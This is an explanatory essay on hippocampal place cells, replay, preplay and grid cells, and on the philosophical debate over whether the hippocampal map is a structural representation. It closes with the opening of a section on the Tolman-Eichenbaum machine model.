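Place fields hardly changed when Duvelle and colleagues locked the doors between boxes (see the previous section). In *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, Widloski and Foster (2022) looked instead at whether replay reflects which places are connected. An open arena can't show this, since the rat can walk straight from any spot to any other, so they placed six barriers in a 90-centimetre square arena. The arena had 12 slots for barriers, which allowed 924 arrangements. Each session had a new arrangement and a new home well. The rats could see and smell through the barriers, so the surroundings changed little.

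For each session, Widloski and Foster scored how much the replayed paths ran alongside nearby barriers rather than across them. They then scored the same paths against the other 923 arrangements. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, the actual arrangement scored higher than 95 per cent of the alternatives, which would happen by chance in only one or two sessions. Replay adapted quickly, even in rats that had encountered dozens of other arrangements in the same arena.

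The place fields changed much less. Between neighbouring sessions, 58 per cent of single-cell comparisons passed a strict test of stability. When Widloski and Foster compared the firing of all the cells together at each spot, 87 per cent passed. Many of the less stable cells seemed to respond to whether a barrier was nearby.

Widloski and Foster also found that the timing of firing between cells had changed. For pairs of places, they measured the typical delay between the firing for one place and the firing for the other while the rat was still. The delay was longer if a barrier stood between the two places, even when they used only cells with stable fields. On the three-place track, if someone put a wall between the middle and the right end, cells B and C would keep their fields, but C would no longer fire soon after B.

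So V can be a short delay between the firing of two cells, and H a short walk between their places. This correspondence includes connections that the place fields alone leave out. A few replays went straight through barriers, so the correspondence is sometimes wrong. Widloski and Foster got the same kind of error in a simulated network whose connections still held traces of an earlier arrangement.

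However, the experimenters changed the maze rather than the cells, so some other part of the brain could have learned where the barriers were and changed both the replays and the rat's routes. Widloski and Foster think the hippocampus may store the arrangement in the connections between place cells, but they accept that the information could come from elsewhere. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* describes simulated replays that also avoid moved barriers, but the modellers supplied the barriers' positions, so the simulation does not explain how a rat learns them.

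### Sequences for places the animal has not visited

Place cells sometimes fire in the order of a path through a place the animal has not yet entered, which is called *preplay*. Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, let four rats run along the stem of a T-shaped track while a see-through barrier kept them out of both arms. They put food in one arm, where the rats could see it, and then let the rats rest for about an hour. Afterwards they removed the barrier and found each cell's field as the rats explored the arms. They could then check whether the cells had already fired during the rest in the order of their fields along the arms.

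Of 1,628 bursts of activity, 120 (7.4 per cent) matched the arm where the rats had seen food, compared with 4.9 per cent expected by chance. Another 4.4 per cent matched the other arm, which was close to chance. Matches for the food arm were also near chance during a rest before the rats saw the track. The effect is fairly small, at around 40 more matching bursts than expected across the four animals. Sequences led away from the food as often as towards it, which doesn't suggest that the rats were simply planning how to reach it.

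Reviewers of *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* objected that George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa had found preplay in animals that had not seen the new place or had any sign of a reward there. If so, preplay can't depend on learning about the place.

Breffle, Germaine and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay*, show how it could happen without such learning. They simulated a network that had learned nothing and had no stored map. Its neurons belonged to random, overlapping clusters, and only neurons that shared a cluster could be connected. On a simulated track, the network received signals that grew steadily stronger or weaker from one end to the other. How strongly a neuron responded to each signal depended partly on its clusters, so neurons in the same cluster tended to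 get similar place fields. In simulated sleep, the network received no information about location, but activity spread through the same connections, and the neurons often fired in an order that matched a path along the track.

On this account, preplay matches the new place because the same wiring shapes both the activity during sleep and the later place fields. Breffle and colleagues call the patterns "pluripotent" because many different experiences could become associated with them. It would be odd to say such a pattern was already about a track the animal had never encountered. Like the coins matched to places in the first section, the pattern has a correspondence that nothing uses yet. Random wiring alone does not explain why Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found more preplay for the arm with food, but seeing the food might have made some of the existing patterns more likely to occur.

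Zhou, Sibille and Dragoi (2025), in *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, studied five rats running around a familiar square maze with sides 150 centimetres long. The experimenters replaced the middle 50 centimetres of one side with a U-shaped detour, did the same on the opposite side in a later session, and then restored the original maze. The cells' fields on the detour had no clear relation to their fields on the piece it replaced. Even so, theta sequences matching the detour appeared within the first lap or two, and matching sequences had already occurred while the rats slept beforehand.

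Zhou and colleagues also found that the cells' activity flickered between the maps of the detour and the ordinary track. The two maps tended to appear in different parts of the theta cycle. The hippocampus can therefore switch between maps within a fraction of a second, even while the rat's surroundings stay the same. This might help the rat compare an old route with a new one, but Zhou and colleagues did not disrupt the flickering to test this.

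### Making place cells fire

Recordings can't establish that place cells affect behaviour. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues tested whether they do in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020) by activating selected cells with light. Mice with their heads held still ran along a two-metre virtual track. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait in a reward zone for three seconds and lick at least three times. If it licked more than ten times elsewhere, the trial ended.

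The experimenters recorded about 600 neurons per session, about 140 of which had place fields on the track. They then activated one group of cells whenever the mouse reached a point in the middle of the track, before the reward zone. When they activated cells with fields in the reward zone, the mice licked more at that point, as if they had reached the reward. On average, only about 15 of the targeted cells responded. When the experimenters activated cells with fields near the start, the mice ran past the reward zone more often than when they activated reward-zone cells. Activating a larger number of neurons without place fields did not produce these effects.

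This is good evidence that place cells affect behaviour and that the effect depends on where their fields are, but much weaker evidence that relations among the cells matter. A set of detectors could produce the same results if firing in one group of cells caused licking and firing in another caused running. The mice that overshot did so after the light had gone off, which fits a mistaken sense of position, but a lingering tendency to run would also explain it. The stimulation also had side effects, suppressing some other place cells and leaving many cells with shifted fields by the end of the session.

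Robinson and colleagues also describe a 2015 experiment by Gaetan de Lavilléon and others. While the animals slept, each spike from a chosen place cell triggered stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway that produces a feeling of reward. After waking, the animals were more likely to visit that cell's place field. The connection between cell and place therefore affected where the animals went, even though they had been asleep and somewhere else when the cell fired. Robinson and colleagues point out that the stimulation would also have rewarded activity in any other neurons that fired at the same time, so the place cell may not have been solely responsible.

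Other researchers have interfered with sharp-wave ripples, the bursts of activity in which replay occurs. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues disrupted ripples in awake rats, which then learned a spatial alternation task less well. In 2019, Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz and colleagues made ripples last longer, and rats learned such a task better. These results suggest that replay helps learning. But disrupting a ripple disrupts the cells' firing as a whole, so it doesn't show whether learning depends on the order in which they fire or only on their being active.

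### Disrupting the order but not the cells

A group led by Fernandez-Ruiz came closer to separating the two in 2023. Neuroscience News' *Unlocking the Dual Memory Codes of the Hippocampus* describes the experiment. While rats ran in a new maze, the researchers used light to stimulate inhibitory neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which disturbed the fine timing of place cells. The cells kept their place fields and normal firing rates, and groups that normally fired together still did, but the cells no longer formed proper theta sequences.

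On the three-place track, for example, cells A, B and C may all fire within one theta cycle, in that order, as a rat passes the middle. If their spikes shift by a few hundredths of a second, the cells still fire in the same cycle and at the same places, but their order no longer matches the track.

When the rats slept afterwards, the groups of cells became active again, but not in the order of the routes the rats had run during stimulation. Replay of familiar routes was normal. The rats could still learn to prefer a place where they had received a reward, but they did badly when they had to find a new path to reward each day. This contrast makes it unlikely that the light had impaired learning in general. It also suggests that the cells' tendency to fire together, which corresponds to how near their fields are, was not enough for finding routes.

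*Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay* (2025) reports a related experiment in which replay remained intact. The researchers stimulated inhibitory neurons in the septum, a region that helps control theta, at chosen points in the theta rhythm while rats ran. Individual cells kept their place codes, but their fine timing broke down. The rats then had trouble learning the harder part of an alternation task, even though stimulation occurred on only about two thirds of trials. Normal replay was therefore not enough for normal learning, and replay may not depend on theta sequences as much as the 2023 experiment suggests. One reviewer of the paper noted that weakening theta also makes theta sequences hard to measure.

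The 2023 experiment seems to have come closest to changing the relations among place cells without changing the cells themselves. It provides half of the test Gładziejewski and Miłkowski proposed, in which weakening the match with the maze should reduce success. But the light affected neurons outside the hippocampus, and disrupted timing could harm learning in ways unrelated to that match.

A more specific test would change the relations so that they fit a different maze. An experimenter might, for example, add the false link between cells A and C from the first section without changing the cells' fields. If the rat then looked for the nonexistent short cut, that would be much harder to explain as general damage. Some of the tools may already exist. Aoki, Yokoi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of theta phase precessing optogenetic intervention on hippocampal neuronal reactivation*, stimulated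 the hippocampus with light as rats crossed part of a track. Place cells with fields there were more active during later ripples if the light had copied the natural timing of spikes within theta, but not if its timing was random. So experimenters can influence which cells take part in later ripples, but they have not yet added a false route.

### Interfering with grid cells

If animals use grid cells for path integration, disrupting those cells should make the animals worse at keeping track of their own movements. Gill, Ancau and colleagues (2017), in *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*, tested this by removing NMDA receptors from the entorhinal cortex and nearby areas in mice. Grid cells lost their normal firing patterns, and the mice became worse at path integration. Other spatial cells in the entorhinal cortex were unaffected. NMDA receptors also have other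 functions in those areas, so the loss of normal grid cell firing may not have been the only cause of the impairment.

Mice bred to model early Alzheimer's disease provide similar but weaker evidence. According to *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model*, these mice have abnormal grid cells. In one task, mice left a refuge in complete darkness, found a food pellet and had to return. Adult mice bred to model the disease went straight back 29 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for healthy adults. But the disease affects much more than grid cells, and the experimenters tested different mice from the ones whose cells they had recorded.

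Changing the grid's spacing would be more informative than destroying the grid. If the distance between peaks stretched from 50 to 60 centimetres, a mouse that still treated one cycle as 50 centimetres would underestimate how far it had gone and should run too far. The New York Stem Cell Foundation's *Uncovering the Secrets Of Our Internal GPS* describes mice whose grids expanded after researchers removed the gene HCN1 from the entorhinal cortex. The mice navigated less well, but this alone doesn't show that they consistently ran too far. Their place fields also became larger, which could have caused some of the problem. Mice that had time to get used to the wider grid might make no consistent error.

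The alignment of the grid with the outside world also varies naturally. Clark and Nolan (2024), in *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour*, recorded grid cells in mice during a location memory task. Sometimes the grid was fixed to the task's track, and sometimes the cells fired according to the distance the mouse had run, regardless of where the track began. When the mice had to rely on path integration, they were more successful if the grid was fixed to the track. Grid cells fired regularly in both cases, so the difference was in how their activity corresponded to places. But the experimenters didn't control the alignment, so attention could have affected both the grid and the mouse's performance.

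This alignment can change within a single journey. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025) reports that grid cells tracked the movements of mice navigating by path integration but switched between frames of reference. Carboncopies' *Dynamic Reference Frames in the Brain's Internal Map* describes a task in which mice searched for a lever in the dark and then returned home. The researchers identified 931 grid cells, which fired at fixed places in the room during the search but changed their frame of reference later in the trial. Averaging the cells' firing over the whole trial would have hidden this change.

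### Are the sequences plans?

Some philosophers think that sequences of place-cell firing show a rat consulting its map to plan a route. Besides Pfeiffer and Foster's results, they cite a 2007 experiment by Adam Johnson and David Redish, in which a rat that took a wrong turn at the last junction of a maze had to run about three metres more. Trained rats often paused at that junction, and their place cells fired in separate sequences that ran ahead along one arm and then the other.

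Segundo-Ortin and Hutto (2019), in *Similarity-Based Cognition*, argue that this does not amount to planning. For it to be planning, other parts of the brain would have to treat the sequences as stand-ins for the available routes, evaluate them and use the result to choose. Johnson and Redish had themselves said that sequences running ahead were not enough without such a process. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto suggest that the early firing may instead be part of the action, as a tennis player's backswing is part of the stroke rather than a plan for it.

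The stimulation results partly answer this objection. Activity in a few place cells can change what an animal does, so other parts of the brain must respond to it. But the mice in Robinson and colleagues' experiment began to lick when the light came on and showed no sign of comparing options. This fits Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's alternative at least as well as it fits planning.

The barrier results are harder to explain as the beginning of one particular movement. Widloski and Foster's rats were standing still, and their replays followed the barriers whichever way the rats were facing. The effect also appeared in most of the activity during pauses, not only in clear replays of a route. But the experiment didn't show that anything in the rat's brain evaluated the replayed routes, so the main objection remains.

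The hippocampus seems to provide some of the information an animal needs to evaluate routes. Petrova (2026), in *Hippocampal neurons shift their activity backward in time to anticipate rewards*, describes a study by Mohammad Yaghoubi, Mark Brandon and colleagues. As mice learned a task, hippocampal activity that had accompanied the reward began to occur before it. A signal that predicts reward could help an animal choose between routes, but these recordings don't show that the mice used it that way.

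Rats can also look ahead and still choose wrongly. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* reports that as rats learned where a reward was, their place cells increasingly fired for places further along the path. The increase was similar on trials where the rats went on to make a mistake and trials where they chose correctly.

Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, found that place cells in rats fired differently depending on which way the animal was heading. Each cell's preferred directions at different places pointed towards a single spot. These spots clustered near the goal and moved when the goal moved. A rat could use such cells to choose a direction from wherever it was, without needing a sequence of place-cell activity that represents the whole route.

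Damage to the hippocampus makes it harder to choose a good detour. *Solving the detour problem in navigation* describes rats that learned an environment two weeks before their hippocampus was damaged. When a barrier then blocked their route, healthy rats readily switched to the next best one, but the damaged rats often did not, and some of their errors lasted for days. They still moved purposefully towards the goal, and did much better than damaged rats that had never seen the environment. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can also take new routes to a familiar goal without the hippocampus. An animal that finds a new route has therefore not necessarily used its hippocampal map.

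The sequences could also help the animal learn rather than plan. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* proposes that replay builds the map by working out how a change in one place affects the rest. In recordings from rats, cells changed their firing at the places where they had been active in replay. In a maze with four rooms, new place fields appeared after replay at a recently locked door. The experiments on theta sequences fit this idea well, because they disrupted the sequences while the rats were running and learning, not while they were pausing to choose.

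If replay helps in this way, the rat could be exploiting the match between its cells and the maze even if it never compares routes before setting off. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that such matches may help explain intelligent behaviour, but deny that they give the cells content.

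## Why do philosophers treat the hippocampal map as the model case, and who disagrees?

Philosophers who think that brains contain structural representations usually start with the rat's hippocampus. Experimenters can record the place cells' activity, measure the maze it corresponds to and see whether the rat finds its food. Few other candidates for mental representation allow all of this. Some critics argue that simple detectors also meet the definition of a structural representation, so if place cells qualify, a plant's daily clock does too. Others accept that the match between brain and maze helps the rat, but deny that this makes the brain's activity accurate or inaccurate about anything. There is better evidence that rats use relations among place cells than that they consult those relations as a person consults a map.

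### Maps as stand-ins

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey asked what a brain state must do to count as a representation. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the question with an imaginary physiologist who reports that kidneys use representations to filter blood. We could understand the physiologist's whole account of how kidneys work and still wonder what the word "representation" added. Ramsey started from ordinary representations such as beliefs and road maps. They are about something, they can be wrong, and what they are about matters to what they cause. A theory of the brain should show how a state can have these features without a little person in the head to interpret it.

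Ramsey argued that detectors fail this test. Suppose someone plants a tree so that it shades a bench in the afternoon. The plan relies on the shadow's position depending on the sun's, but the person wants shade, not information about where the sun is. Likewise, a state that responds reliably to something, and has a useful effect because it does, may be only a link in a causal chain.

Ramsey thinks maps do better because a system can use them as stand-ins. His example is a toy car with an S-shaped groove. As the car rolls forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car follows an S-shaped road. Nobody has to interpret the groove, but we can't explain why the car stays on the road without mentioning that the groove and the road have the same shape. In a 2016 paper that Segundo-Ortin and Hutto quote, Ramsey describes place cells as "surrogative stand-ins within a broader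 map-like neural structure". The broader structure matters because a single cell that fires at a single spot looks like a detector. Morgan lists the first place cells among the detectors that neuroscientists have reported.

Ramsey defended talk of maps mainly because it helps explain behaviour. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski point out that a useful fiction could do the same, so they make the stronger claim, set out in the first section, that the map's correspondence to the environment causes the behaviour to succeed. They also compare two people crossing a city. One knows the way by heart and turns left at the church and right at the second crossing. The streets prompt each move, as a detector's surroundings prompt its responses. The other is new to the city and follows a satellite navigation system, so her moves depend on what happens inside the device.

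Place cells would work like the device if their activity could unfold without input from the maze, another part of the brain used that activity to choose actions, and the choices were better the more closely the activity resembled the real routes. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski take replay as a sign of such use, though they say only that it "presumably" serves planning.

William Bechtel instead used the history of the research to argue, in *Investigating Neural Representations* (2016), against the view that talk of representation is a gloss scientists add after working out the mechanism. O'Keefe and his successors supposed early on that certain cells represent places, which led them to ask questions such as which cues make a cell fire and where it gets information about distance and direction. The search for answers helped lead to the discovery of grid cells. This history shows that the idea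 was productive, although scientists have also made discoveries with ideas that turned out to be false.

Nicholas Shea gave the most detailed account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He starts from a task, an outcome that a system brings about in varied circumstances and that natural selection, learning or a similar process has reinforced. For the rat, the task might be reaching food by a short route. A structural correspondence gives the vehicles content if it helps explain how the system performs the task. One condition is that later processing is sensitive to the relation between the vehicles.

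Place cells meet this condition if activity spreads from each cell to those that usually fire with it, and some further process picks the route with the shortest sequence. The rat would then reach its food quickly because cells that fire together correspond to places that are close together, so co-activation would represent nearness. Shea thinks the recordings suggest that rats plan with these sequences, but nobody has yet found a process in the brain that picks the shortest one.

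### Do detectors meet the same definition?

Morgan argues that Ramsey's distinction between maps and detectors collapses. He takes his definition of a map from the psychologist Randy Gallistel, for whom a map is a brain system that corresponds in structure to something outside it, is kept in correspondence by causal influence from that thing, and guides the animal's behaviour towards it. Morgan takes his definition of a detector from the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom a detector is a state that responds to some condition and that evolution or learning has put in control of behaviour because it responds to that condition.

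Morgan claims that whatever fits one definition fits the other. If a state responds reliably to temperature, its possible values line up with the possible temperatures, which is already a structural correspondence. A car's oil light distinguishes fewer conditions than its fuel gauge, but both measure something. He also rejects the lesson of the tree. Fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid extreme heat, and these neurons can do this and also carry information about where the heat is.

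Morgan's main example is the circadian clock, a chemical cycle of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the Earth's rotation. Both Gallistel and Dretske count it as a representation. Plants have such clocks too, so Morgan concludes that structural representations need not have anything to do with minds. Ramsey told him that plant clocks might qualify. By contrast, a Somalian cavefish whose ancestors lived without sunlight for millions of years has an internal cycle of 47 hours, which fits neither definition because it matches nothing in the environment that the fish needs to deal with.

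Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Nirshberg and Shapiro argued in 2020 that maps and detectors differ only in degree, and Marco Facchin argued in 2021 that structural representations fail Ramsey's test.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer Morgan with the altered thermostat from the first section. It works without the ordering, whereas a rat with altered links between its place cells should get lost. This answer works less well for circadian clocks. They get no correction from daylight at night, so their states must follow one another in the right order and at the right pace. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski could accept that clocks qualify, because they allow structural representations to range from very simple ones to human mental models. But if the class includes plant clocks, we learn little about whether the hippocampal map is like a belief or a memory by placing it in that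 class.

### Stricter definitions, applied to place cells

Artiga thinks the two sides have been using different definitions. He sets out five, each stricter than the last, and asks whether any picks out a special kind of representation.

On the most lenient definition, the correspondence only has to explain how the system uses each vehicle by itself. The cricket's ultrasound cell qualifies, since its two states match the two conditions the cricket needs to tell apart. Place cells also qualify fairly easily. When Robinson and colleagues activated cells with fields in the reward zone, mice licked more, so the link between those cells and that place affects behaviour.

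The next definition requires the system to use the relations between its vehicles. This excludes the cricket's cell, which fires fifty times as fast when on as when off. If a drug doubled that ratio, the cricket would escape from bats just as often. Even the visual cortex may not qualify, because its map-like layout may only reduce wiring. In that case, the animal would see equally well if some cells changed places and kept their connections. A map-like layout is therefore not enough to make a brain area work as a map, and the hippocampus may work as one without such a layout.

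However, Artiga finds that simple associative learning also meets this definition. A bee that has learned to link yellow with nectar finds nectar because the link in its brain matches a lasting link in the world. If a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, the bees there may learn to look for pink, but this won't help them once the paint has gone. The best evidence that place cells are used in this way is the 2023 experiment from the previous section, in which disrupting the order of firing made rats bad at finding new routes.

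Artiga then adds Shea's condition that some component must respond to the relation itself. He illustrates it with a theory of how the brain tracks which features belong to the same object. In this theory, when an animal sees a yellow circle and a green square, the cells for "yellow" and "circle" fire in step, and other neurons respond to their firing together. The 2023 experiment supports the view that place cells also meet Shea's condition. If the loss of order caused the rats' difficulty, something in the brain must normally respond to order, though nobody has identified what it is.

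A stricter definition still requires the system to perform a variety of mathematical operations on its vehicles. The numbers on football shirts support only one operation, checking whether two players are the same person. An insect returning to food compares a stored view of the place with what it sees now, and moves to reduce the difference. Models of this process use more than one operation, including subtraction and averaging.

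Artiga thinks place cells probably qualify here, but grid cells look like better candidates because their code would allow the brain to add and subtract. Mice with disrupted grid cells are worse at path integration, which fits this idea but doesn't show which operations their brains normally perform.

The strictest definition also requires offline use, which means using the vehicles when current input from the surroundings is not driving them. Replay in a resting rat is offline, but it might occur without the rat using it. Artiga addresses this by assuming, as Shea does, that rats choose short routes by selecting short sequences. The experiments that disrupted sharp-wave ripples suggest that offline activity helps rats learn, but not that rats compare sequences before they set off. Place cells therefore meet the strictest definition only if rats do select routes this way, or if helping with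 learning counts as offline use.

Artiga doubts that even this definition shows that exploiting a correspondence makes something a clear case of representation. The cricket's cell depends on a correspondence too, and few people consider it a clear case. The rat differs because it also uses its map offline, but the ability to deal with absent things is already a standard reason for believing in representations, so the correspondence itself may add little to the case.

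Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would reply that offline planning succeeds only to the extent that the internal sequence resembles the real route. Artiga accepts that correspondences help explain success but questions whether they also explain why something counts as a representation. The two sides really disagree only if being a representation involves more than playing a certain part in explaining success.

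Artiga also doubts that the conditions normally occur together. Circadian clocks can run for days without light, so even a simple detector of time can work offline. The conditions may also occur separately in the hippocampal region, if grid cells perform arithmetic mainly while the animal moves and place cells replay routes mainly while it rests. "Structural representation" might then name several separate abilities, though researchers could still ask which of them a given group of cells has.

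### When is a correspondence a map?

Camp (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, agrees that the correspondence between place cells and places is significant, but asks why it should make the cells a map. Every mark on a paper map has a spatial relation to every other mark, so moving the dot for Paris changes its distances from the other cities at the same time. Links between place cells could in principle change one by one.

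Camp imagines three navigation systems that a rat might have, all built from the same place cells. The first stores a list of pairs, such as "1 leads to 2" and "2 leads to 4". It joins pairs into chains, counts the links in each and chooses the shortest. The second replays parts of earlier journeys, joins them where they share a place, and chooses the quickest combination. In the third, activity spreads from the starting cell to every cell that has fired with it before, then to the cells that have fired with those, and so on until it reaches the goal. Cells with fewer than two active neighbours then switch off, which removes the dead ends and leaves a route.

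All three systems find routes by exploiting a structural correspondence, but they can go wrong in different ways. The systems that use lists or replay might overlook a route or copy one incorrectly. The spreading system avoids those errors because it searches the whole array at once, but it doesn't produce a separate, stable record of each route for later use. Camp considers the spreading system the most map-like of the three.

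The recordings do not settle which system rats have. In Johnson and Redish's experiment, place cells fired in sequences along one arm of the maze and then the other, which looks more like considering routes one at a time than searching the whole map at once. But spreading activity might produce similar sequences.

Patrick Butlin questions whether map-like form is what matters. In *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2021), he prefers an idea from artificial intelligence that defines a model by what it represents, such as what would happen if the system took a certain action. The system could store this information as a chart, a list or a set of equations. On this view, all three of Camp's systems could provide a model of the maze. But the view assumes that the system's states have content, so it can't explain where that content comes from.

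### What would make the map right or wrong?

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto imagine a street map of Sydney that also fits New York, though perhaps less closely. If a map were about whatever it fits, this one would be about both cities. The same problem arises for place cells, since the pattern of links that matches one maze could match many others.

One reply is that a map is about whatever its user is using it to deal with, so it is about Sydney when a visitor uses it to get around Sydney. Another is that an internal map is about whatever natural selection or learning shaped it to deal with. These replies can conflict. Suppose a rat has learned the layout of one room and then enters a similar room, where its place cells at first fire in the same way. The first reply implies that the rat has a partly wrong map of the second room, while the second implies that it has a correct map of the first room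 and is using it in the wrong place.

Each reply also leaves some of the activity described in the previous section hard to explain. A sleeping rat that replays a route is not navigating a maze, so its current use of the map does not settle what the replay is about. The rat's history can settle this, because the rat learned the route in a particular maze. But history is little help with preplay of a track the animal has never encountered.

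By contrast, Ramsey argued in 2007 that the scientist's question determines what the map is about. If a theory explains how a rat finds its way home, the map in that theory is about the rat's surroundings. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until someone studied them. He suggests looking instead at what causes changes in the map and what the map helps the animal do.

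Segundo-Ortin and Hutto regard this problem as secondary, because choosing between Sydney and New York assumes that the map is about something. They deny that structural correspondence alone supplies accuracy conditions, the conditions under which a representation would be right or wrong. Defenders of structural representations argue that because a vehicle can match its target more or less closely, it can be more or less accurate, and therefore has content. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reject the step from matching to accuracy. For example, the level of the tide corresponds to the position of the moon, and people can use it to make true or false claims about the moon, but the water itself is not right or wrong about anything.

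Unlike the tide, a rat's map guides behaviour that can fail. The philosopher Jonny Lee argues that some systems adjust their behaviour when an internal structure does not match the task, and that the idea of error helps explain how they work. If so, these systems have accuracy conditions, and their internal structures have content. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply with the example of a machine that has a set of keys, only one of which opens a certain lock. The machine tries one key after another, moving on when it senses resistance, until the lock opens. It responds to mismatches and corrects them, but none of the keys misrepresents the lock.

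The machine can correct a mismatch without representing anything, but it is less clear that the rat is like the machine. The machine detects a mismatch only by putting a key in the lock, and relations among the keys don't guide what it does. A rat with a false link between cells A and C might set off for an untried short cut that does not exist. To predict where it will go, we need to know which places the link connects, so it is natural to say that the rat's map is wrong about them. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could still describe this as a poor match between brain and maze, without calling the map false.

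Shea holds that if the correspondence explains why the animal succeeds at its task, and a failure of correspondence explains why it fails, then that failure is an error and nothing further needs explaining. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto want more from a theory of content. They argue that theories based on natural selection can explain why a frog snaps at small dark dots, but cannot determine whether its visual system represents them as dots, as flies or as food. Similarly, a rat's success in the maze may not settle whether co-activation represents short distances, short walks or easy journeys. Shea could accept some vagueness about this, while Segundo-Ortin and Hutto take it as a sign that the explanation does not need content.

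### Has anyone observed a neural map?

Some philosophers hold that structural representations are working parts of the brain, in which case neuroscientists should be able to observe them. Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that nobody has. He uses a definition from Gładziejewski with four conditions: a vehicle must resemble its target in structure, this resemblance must guide action, it must be able to guide action even when the target isn't affecting the vehicle, and the system must be able to detect the vehicle's errors. Facchin concludes that no single neurons, maps laid out across brain tissue, or patterns of population activity have been shown to meet all four.

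He adds that a representation is a relation between a vehicle and its target, so recording neurons alone could at best reveal the vehicle. This is a smaller problem for place cells, because experimenters can measure both vehicle and target by recording a rat's neurons while tracking its position. They have rarely managed, however, to change how well the two match.

Place cells are hard to fit to Facchin's version of structural resemblance. It requires each relevant part of a vehicle to match only one part of the target, just as a dot on a good map can't stand for both Paris and Rome. But some place cells have several fields in the same enclosure, so one cell can correspond to several places. Patterns across many cells identify places better, but they occur one after another, so it is hard to see them as parts of a single vehicle. Shea's definition requires only a set of vehicles, which could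 be active at different times. So whether anyone has observed a structural representation in the hippocampus depends partly on whether the whole map has to be present at once.

### Who reads the map?

Guest and Martin (2025), in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, criticise the concept of a cognitive map itself. Their title comes from Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake cannot list a cake among its ingredients, even a small one. They argue that explaining navigation by a map in the head has the same fault, because something has to read the map. If that reader needs the intelligence that the theory was supposed to explain, then the reader needs its own explanation, and so on without end.

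Guest and Martin also argue that the concept, as neuroscientists now use it, specifies neither a function (what the brain computes) nor a mechanism (how the brain computes it). Researchers often use "cognitive map" as another name for the hippocampus or for the ability to navigate. In their view, place cells can't supply a function or a mechanism, because the firing of place cells itself needs explaining. A correlation between brain activity and a layout can't supply them either. The temperature and moisture of a brick in an outside wall correlate with the weather, but few people would conclude that the brick represents the weather.

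A theory can avoid the regress if whatever reads the map can be much simpler than the whole animal. In Ramsey's toy car, a rudder follows the groove, and in Camp's spreading system, each cell only has to pass on activity. The arithmetic of the grid code is also a definite function. So a theory that includes a cognitive map can explain something, as long as it describes the operations that use the map.

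The criticism still applies to research that finds a map-like pattern and treats the pattern as the explanation. A computer model that navigates well would not fully answer the criticism either. Guest and Martin warn against inferring that a model is true because it works, since different processes can produce the same output. They do not insist that researchers abandon the term "cognitive map", but they ask them to make clear whether it refers to an ability, the role of a brain region or a theory, and to specify the vehicles and operations if it refers to a theory.

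### Borrowing the example for predictive models

Defenders of predictive processing often use the hippocampal example. On their theory, the brain contains a generative model, an internal model of how causes in the world produce sensory signals. The brain uses the model to predict those signals and corrects it when the predictions are wrong. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski treat the generative model as a structural representation and the senses as detectors that keep it accurate. The hippocampus seems to offer a precedent, since its activity can anticipate sensory input and may help the animal because it matches the world. But the evidence from place cells doesn't extend to generative models in general. In the hippocampus, researchers can identify particular cells, a relation among them and a maze with a known layout. A generative model is supposed to match the hidden causes of sensory signals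 and their probabilities, which are much harder to pair with particular brain states. Good predictions don't establish such a match either. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well, although the planets don't move around the Earth on the circles he described.

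## How does the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine learn relations and reuse them?

The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine (TEM) is a neural network model of the hippocampal region. It learns how the locations in a certain kind of environment relate to one another, and keeps this knowledge separate from its memory of what it found at each location. In a new environment of the same kind, it can therefore predict what it will find by following a link it has never travelled. During training, some of its units start to fire like grid cells and others like place cells. The model also led to a prediction about remapping that recordings from rats and mice support. However, its designers built in the separation between locations and objects, and at least one other model could probably explain the remapping result too.

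### Predicting what lies along a new link

Guest and Martin want theories of cognitive maps to specify the maps' vehicles and the operations on them. The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine (TEM) specifies both. Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, start with a prediction problem. An agent moves around a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links, with an object at each node. At each step, the model receives only the object at the current node and a label for the next move, such as "north", and has to predict the next object. It does not choose the moves and is not told its location.

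*Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) uses a simple loop as an example. The agent starts at a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. When it then goes west, anyone who knows how directions work will expect the cat, even though the agent has never gone from the pig to the cat.

With this kind of knowledge, the agent can learn where every link leads by visiting each node once, instead of having to travel every link. For example, a hexagonal patch of 19 nodes has 42 links, but a walk of 18 steps can reach every node. Similarly, if we know Bob's family and hear that Emily is his daughter, we can work out how she is related to everyone else in it.

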